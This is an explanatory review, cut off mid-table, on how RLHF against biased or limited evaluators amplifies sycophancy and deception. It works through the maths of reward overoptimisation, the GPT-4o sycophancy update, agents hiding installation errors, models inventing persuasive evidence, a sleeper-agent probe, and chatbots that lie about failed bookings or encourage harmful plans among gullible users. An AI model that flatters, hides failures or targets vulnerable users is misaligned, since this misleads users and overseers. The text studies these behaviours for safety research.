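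People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is more likely to have given the more cautious answers, by 31 percentage points. Dandekar and colleagues class this as a small effect, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. They excluded 113 of the original 259 participants in quality checks and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may have changed what people believed about the car, or it may have made them value safety more regardless of those beliefs, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

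If the effect carries over to language models, a rater comparing two plans for changing a database might prefer the quick one for a reliable agent and the one with more backups for an unreliable agent. The right answer can therefore change as the agent changes during training, but the rater's impression of the agent may date from an earlier version. Dandekar and colleagues suggest collecting preferences in rounds, showing raters the current agent's behaviour between rounds, and telling them about the agent's known limits. They concede that it is hard to predict before training how an agent will perform afterwards.

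## Why does training against a biased evaluator enlarge the bias?

A small bias in evaluators' choices can produce a large change in a model. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, matching the user's beliefs raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to at most 56%, yet a model trained on such choices can end up agreeing with users far more than 56% of the time. Training searches for responses with a high measured reward rather than copying evaluators' choices, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the measurement overrates it.

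### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. The scoring error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response scores about 5.6 above the mean.

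Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how good the winner really is. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and both average zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction here is 1/(1 + 4), so a response that scores 5.6 is worth about 1.1. The error averages zero across the 100 responses, but it is about 4.5 in the one the developer keeps. Selection has turned zero-mean noise into a systematic overestimate, which grows with the number of candidates.

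| Responses to choose from | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

This affects training only if a response's error stays the same each time it is scored. If a person judged the winner afresh, its next score would be about 1.1 on average, and training would stop favouring it for a lucky error. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Its errors from fitting a limited number of noisy choices remain until the developer retrains it, so the policy can receive the same undeserved reward at every step.

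Reducing the noise lowers the winner's score but raises its true quality. If the developer averages four independent ratings, which halves the error's standard deviation, the winner of 100 responses has a score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8. Even with the noisier scores, quality keeps rising as the developer chooses from more responses. This kind of noise therefore wastes much of the optimisation effort but doesn't make the model worse.

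### How a 55–45 preference becomes 76% agreement

Bias can make the model worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much training enlarges evaluators' preference for agreement. They assume that the algorithm finds the best possible policy for the usual RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty. They write the penalty as KL/β, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure, the reverse of its meaning in the formula in the first section. The best policy is then

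new probability of a response = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the model gives responses it could already write, and each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^β.

Now take any feature g of a response, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief (1 if it does, 0 if not). The formula implies that

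change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when the covariance, measured over the starting model's responses, is positive. This happens if agreeing responses have larger weights on average than corrections do. When the pressure is weak, comparing average rewards is enough. Agreement rises if the average reward for agreeing is higher than the average reward for correcting, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap.

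The reward gap comes from evaluators' choices in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing response, averaged over all mixed pairs. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

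Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every mixed pair, perhaps because some of them share the misconception. The reward gap is then log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. Suppose also that 30% of the starting model's responses agree with the user, and that all agreeing responses earn one reward and all corrections earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

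| β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

With β = 10, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.19 because training compounds the raters' slight preference for agreement ten times.

Best-of-N selection can enlarge the bias without any training. If 30% of responses agree with the user, and the developer draws four and keeps the highest-scoring one, an agreeing response wins whenever at least one of the four agrees, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. A 51–49 preference for agreement would give the same 76% as a stronger one, because selection depends only on which score is highest. In practice, scores vary among agreeing responses and among corrections, so a good correction can beat a mediocre agreeing response, and a small bias has less effect than this.

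The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If only 1% of its responses agreed, training with β = 10 would raise that to 7%. The bias therefore has little effect on a model that already answers correctly and rarely abandons its answer.

### Why the average can mislead

A majority of raters can prefer the agreeing response to the correction in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 55–45 in nine pairs out of ten, but the correction in the tenth is so clear that it wins 95–5. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then −0.11, and light training makes the model agree less.

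The opposite can happen under strong pressure, because the exponential weights give the highest rewards far more influence than the average reward. Suppose every correction earns 0, while agreeing responses earn −0.1 on average, but one in a hundred of them is unusually charming and earns 1. With light training (β = 1), agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With β = 10, it rises to 99%, and nearly all of those responses are charming ones. A developer who tested the model only after light training would conclude that training was fixing the problem.

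Real reward models also fit evaluators' choices imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias statistic still guarantees a positive gap if the statistic is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. The condition is strict. In the 55–45 example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the reward model has to be within 1.8 percentage points of the raters on average. The gap may well be positive even when the condition isn't met.

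### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from a user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128 responses.

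The reward models scored the truthful responses higher on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing responses the higher average score, and so would have rewarded a model for going along with the error. Disputing the model's answer led to this slightly more often than suggesting a wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on them. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This result was not guaranteed, because they had measured the gap on a different model's responses. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

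These tests support the second half of the argument, that a tilted reward changes behaviour. They start from finished reward models, so they don't show that human raters caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

### Subtracting the bias from the reward

If agreement earns an undeserved bonus, a developer can take the bonus away. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

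penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections)

The developer subtracts this from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, or subtracts nothing if the formula gives a negative number. In the 55–45 example the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. Agreement doesn't fall further because the penalty removes only the increase that training would have caused. Among all policies that avoid increasing agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average.

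They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, and the developer also has to know which users are mistaken, or the model would lose points for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is often implicit, as when a response accepts a false premise without comment, so any detector will miss some of it.

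Suppose the detector in the example misses one agreeing response in ten. Those responses keep their full bonus, so training with β = 10 favours them. Agreement rises from 30% to 41% of responses, and undetected responses grow from a tenth of the agreeing ones to nearly half. But the share of responses the detector flags falls from 27% to 23%, so the developer would believe sycophancy had declined. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against a detector risks exploiting its systematic errors in this way.

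### When more optimisation makes things worse

Before this theory, Gao and colleagues had measured what happens when a developer optimises too hard against a reward model. Having people check thousands of responses would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked its responses with the gold model.

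At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and c the later damage, and both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

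Selection on normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Larger reward models and more data reduced this fall, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

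The gold score stands for what the evaluators would have said, which is not necessarily the truth. If evaluators prefer agreement, a gold model that imitates them well will also give agreement higher scores. The curve therefore shows only the harm from copying the evaluators imperfectly, and a policy at its peak could still be highly sycophantic. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want.

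Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps with the first problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predict that dividing training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds c × d × log k to the final gold score. But new comparisons from the same raters contain the same bias. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when models and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

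### What later work changed

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning where the reward comes from a written list of criteria rather than a learned reward model. On a medical test, the more trustworthy score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%. On a science test, the more trustworthy score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

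The curve can also take other shapes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), their analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. The shape depends on how the reward's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours, so knowing that a reward model is imperfect isn't enough to predict the curve.

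Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much extra data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40%. Under this theory, the KL divergence at which optimisation should stop grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors, and stopping sooner wastes data.

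In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels instead of people. The proposed rule accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak gain, and it still held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns.

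### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, is the best-known case of this problem in a released product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had reported in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

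The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Under this theory, a change of weights could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.1 points below a correction, and the user ratings score it 0.3 points above. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, agreement has a net disadvantage of 0.02 points, and training with β = 10 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 26%. If they make up 40%, agreement has a net advantage of 0.06 points, and the rate rises to 44%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

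The update generally did well in evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

The user trials were a weak check on this particular fault because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and so shared any bias that the new reward had introduced. The expert testers judged the model against the behaviour that OpenAI had said it wanted, so their judgments were closer to a reference measurement, though an imprecise one.

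By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more influence and let volunteers try some models early.

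OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but we can't tell how much they contributed. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Objections in the middle of a task

A person's feedback can also push a model towards agreement after training. Many AI agents run inside a scaffold, software that passes their work back to them for further attempts, and a person may object at several points. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) simulated this by having six models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the 200 reviews were fake. In one condition, the user then told the model it was wrong, whatever it had answered.

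When the user contradicted them, the models changed between 15.5% and 34% of their answers, compared with between 4% and 11% when the user only asked them to reconsider. After the contradiction, accuracy fell in all six models, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. This is close to what we'd expect from models that defer to the user. They were initially right about 60% of the time and changed about a quarter of their answers, so if they were equally likely to change right and wrong answers, accuracy would fall by about 5 points.

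However, the study's figures conflict. It also reports that 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by 13 points. GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before the contradiction and 96.5% after it. With those rates, it could have changed at most 11% of its answers, but the study reports that it changed 15.5%.

Jittham concludes that sycophancy compounds as agents receive more feedback. The experiment can't establish this, because the user contradicted the model only once, on one kind of task, and the model wasn't working as an agent. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. If deployed agents do yield to users' objections in this way, a reviewer who wrongly objects to a correct step will get back a version that agrees with the objection, and may take it as confirmation.

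## When does a system learn to look good to evaluators instead of being good?

Even unbiased evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour, because they judge only what they can see. Good and bad behaviour that look the same to an evaluator earn the same reward, and if the bad behaviour looks better, training favours it.

### The robot hand

OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

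The camera showed where the hand and the object were in the picture, but not how far apart they were in depth. That distance was unobservable, like the state missing from the output in Bechhoefer's example. More evaluators watching the same clips could not have measured it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth.

Longer clips might also have helped by showing whether the hand could lift the object it seemed to have grasped. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the same method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where each clip lasted one or two seconds and people took three to five seconds to answer. OpenAI could fix the camera problem only because it had noticed the trick.

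### What deception means here

Deception here means behaviour that gives evaluators false beliefs, and that a system has learned because those beliefs earned it reward. It doesn't require intent. The robot had no concept of a camera or an evaluator, and training reinforced the hand positions that people rated highly.

A model that makes a mistake, such as getting a date wrong, creates a false belief, but it is deceptive in this sense only if training rewarded the error for being convincing. Sycophancy can overlap with deception, but it can also arise when evaluators see everything and prefer agreement.

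### Hidden error messages

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the behaviour by how good it probably was. If o is what the evaluator sees, and B(s | o) is the probability they give to each possible course of events s, then

apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × true value of s

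Ordinary RLHF treats these ratings as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent value and trains the system to maximise that.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. Suppose a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

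If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent never tried CUDA, and the outcome is worth 1, or it tried, failed and hid the error, and the outcome is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who finds both equally likely rates this log at −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it makes the outcome look 2 points better even though it is actually 1 point worse.

If half of all CUDA installations succeed, the agent's options compare as follows.

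| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The best policy attempts the task and shows any error, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy and it also looks better to them. Here, evaluators overestimate the selected policy by 1.5 points on average.

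With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hid its errors would be certain of this and would rate the silent log at its true value of −5. The deception works because the evaluator has not updated their beliefs to match the agent's behavior.

### When suspicion backfires

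Making evaluators more suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose that only 10% of CUDA installations succeed, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect its 1 point. An evaluator who sees no CUDA output and is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure rates stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation without hiding errors is worth −2.5, and the evaluator rates it at −2.5 too. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure is rated higher than a suspected hidden one.

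Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for when an agent gives up true value so that evaluators underestimate its performance less. They compare the agent to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting with their adviser explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Both problems can occur in the same task. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. This time the log reports failures but not successes. If evaluators are 90% sure that no message means success, the agent does best in training by not trying to install NumPy. That looks like 5.5 points to the evaluators but is worth 1, while an honest attempt is worth 3. If evaluators are only 10% sure, the agent turns on long, detailed logging that they would rather not read, and the true value falls from 3 to 2.5.

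Lang and colleagues prove that one of the two problems must occur whenever RLHF picks a worse policy than the best one for this reason, as long as each course of events always produces the same observations. The core of the proof is an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. The gap can grow only if the overestimate grows or the underestimate shrinks. This doesn't show how large the loss is or how often it happens in real training. The examples use a few possible events and a simulated evaluator.

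### Would it help to know what evaluators believe?

A developer who knew what evaluators inferred from each log could correct for those inferences when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three.

It failed in the version in the table above because the evaluator's choices don't contain enough information to determine how much they value each outcome. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two. Values of 10 and 10 would explain the choices, but so would 0 for a success without suppression and 20 for a success with it. A developer who settled on the second pair would train the agent to hide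 errors. The same ambiguity was present in one of the approach's three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. Here, though, some ambiguity remains even though the developer already knows exactly how the evaluator reasons. In practice the developer would also have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs, which differ between people. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the learned reward, but their result holds only where there is no ambiguity to begin with.

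### Testing real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied, an average of 34 per problem.

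The question-answering model was trained with two different rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

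They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

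| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

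Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a lack of effort could explain the rise in error rates. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The outputs also changed in ways that could explain the errors. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Its incorrect programs had fewer separate, labelled parts and were more tangled, so people relied more on their own tests. In one case, a pre-RLHF program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The post-RLHF program passed only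 26.8% of the full set but passed all the evaluator's tests.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect. The comparison is less clear for question answering, because the correctness reward ignored the model's arguments and so did not favor persuasive ones.

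### A detector that failed

Some researchers hope to catch deception by looking inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Earlier work had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained by its developers to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe had a 99.3% chance of ranking a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

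Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe with many settings on the models from the RLHF experiment, but it did little better than guessing. This fits a definition of deception that leaves out intent. The sleeper agent learned to behave in two distinct ways, and a probe can test for the switch between them. A model that has learned a persuasive style may use it for both right and wrong answers, with no internal sign that it treats the wrong ones as false.

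### What the model and its reward could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and about 86% to 88% failed this check. The reward models received none of the passage.

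The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Almost the only way to raise the reward was to give a better argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the training with the general reward, the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. They conclude that Wen and colleagues' results come largely from an unrealistic setup.

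The rerun is strong evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy when the model and the reward both have the necessary information. It is weaker evidence on whether RLHF makes errors more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. People could approve a larger share of the wrong answers even as wrong answers become rarer. If they approved 70% of wrong answers in both cases, cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 28% would reduce the share of all answers that were wrong but approved from 35% to about 20%.

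Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. They report that reward hacking disappeared, meaning that accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result, since the text was missing again. The experiment is also a weak test of deception, because accuracy stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, and a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

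*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. The original study doesn't mention this choice. But the evaluators had the passage, so the reward model was given less information than the people it stood in for.

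The reply is somewhat persuasive, because Lang and colleagues describe just such a reward, one that can't detect the truth. But if we accept it, the question-answering results show what RLHF does when neither the model nor the reward can find the right answer, and they are weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training.

The programming results are more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

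### Small models and short time limits

The models in the human study were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. Size matters because a model can earn approval by being right or by being convincing, and a weak model often can't be right. The 72% accuracy in the rerun suggests that a better model with enough information will earn approval by being right when it can. However, developers also train strong models on problems those models can't yet solve, and on those problems a strong model, like a weak one, often can't earn approval by being right.

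The time limits made evaluators less reliable. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, and most people can read about a fifth of that in three minutes. Even before RLHF, more than 40% of the readers' verdicts were wrong. The limits alone can't explain why errors increased after RLHF, because they were the same for both models. But they probably made the increase larger, since someone who had read the whole passage would recognise an invented quotation. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, so nobody knows how quickly the effect would shrink with more time.

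Three minutes is plausible for paid rating, and Wen and colleagues note that voters on public comparison sites often spend about a minute. The experiment is least informative about careful experts with plenty of time.

### Deceiving only some users

Paid evaluators usually work from instructions, but users who click thumbs up or thumbs down can reward whatever they like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns from these users' feedback. Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on user feedback has caused problems in real products but doubts that this evidence applies to paid evaluators.

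Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Training ran in rounds, each using feedback on the latest version of the chatbot.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or another ticket and the booking system returned an error. The user couldn't see the error, and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should make the trip at all, for example because of the weather, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. This is a conversational version of Lang and colleagues' hidden error message, and it can deceive even the most careful user because the user can't see the evidence.

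In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist, and some wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Most real users would presumably not reward this, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they might rate a harmful response highly. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent.

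Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The small share is no protection because the chatbot still gains approval by treating these users differently. Suppose gameable users give a thumbs up only for encouragement, and everyone else gives one only for sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice then gets a thumbs up from 98% of users, while one that encourages only the gameable users gets a thumbs up from everyone.

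| The chatbot gives | Share of conversations with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Sound advice to everyone | 98% |
| Encouragement to everyone | 2% |
| Encouragement to gameable users, sound advice to the rest | 100% |

Targeting raises the average by only 2 points, but training can change how the chatbot responds to one kind of user without changing how it responds to others. In conversations with gameable users, encouragement earns all the reward. But the chatbot needs some sign of which users are gameable. If both groups wrote identical messages, it would have to treat them alike, and training would favor sound advice.

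Targeting is also hard to notice. A developer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and sometimes better.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

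The trained models also wrote out their reasoning in a space that users couldn't see. Some of it looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it consisted of arguments that the rewarded behaviour was good for the user. Training had shaped the behaviour through ratings alone, without written reasoning, so these arguments may be weak evidence of what caused it.

The study shows that this kind of training can lead a model to target gullible users, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues wrote the signs of gullibility into the users' descriptions, whereas real users may reveal less about themselves. They also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic, because harmful actions in it reliably led to good experiences.

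### Human ratings and automatic scorers

Later evidence linking deception to human ratings is limited. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots misled customers, but they were small models trained on simulated feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved a far larger model and real users' ratings, but the reported problem was flattery, which users can see, rather than a concealed failure.

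Cheating on an automatic scorer differs from misleading a human evaluator, though both start from a reward with blind spots. When a model's score on written criteria rises while its true performance falls, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the model has exploited a scorer that has no beliefs to mislead. Researchers would have to test separately whether the result would also fool a person. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important, but this doesn't show whether human or automatic reward, if either, taught it to do so.

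Wen and colleagues' programming experiment falls between the two. The reward came automatically from two simple tests, which they chose to imitate how people check code. The resulting programs then fooled real people, who had written their own tests and had never seen the ones used in training. A model can therefore learn to mislead people without a person ever rating its work, if the automatic check misses the same errors that people miss.

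## Can people be helped to judge AI output more accurately?

Many errors get past evaluators who lack the time, knowledge or evidence to recognise them. Developers have tried to supply these, usually with another AI model that points out faults, looks up sources, argues the other side or splits a long task into smaller questions. In the equation y = h(x) + b + v, an aid can widen what the evaluator sees (h) or reduce the noise (v). It can also add to the bias (b), because people may repeat the aid's mistakes.

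### Accuracy where the model is wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer was taken as the panel's. Without help, the panels were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model alone.

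Some panels saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Others saw the question split into subtasks by Google's Gemini, with many of the answers already filled in.

| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
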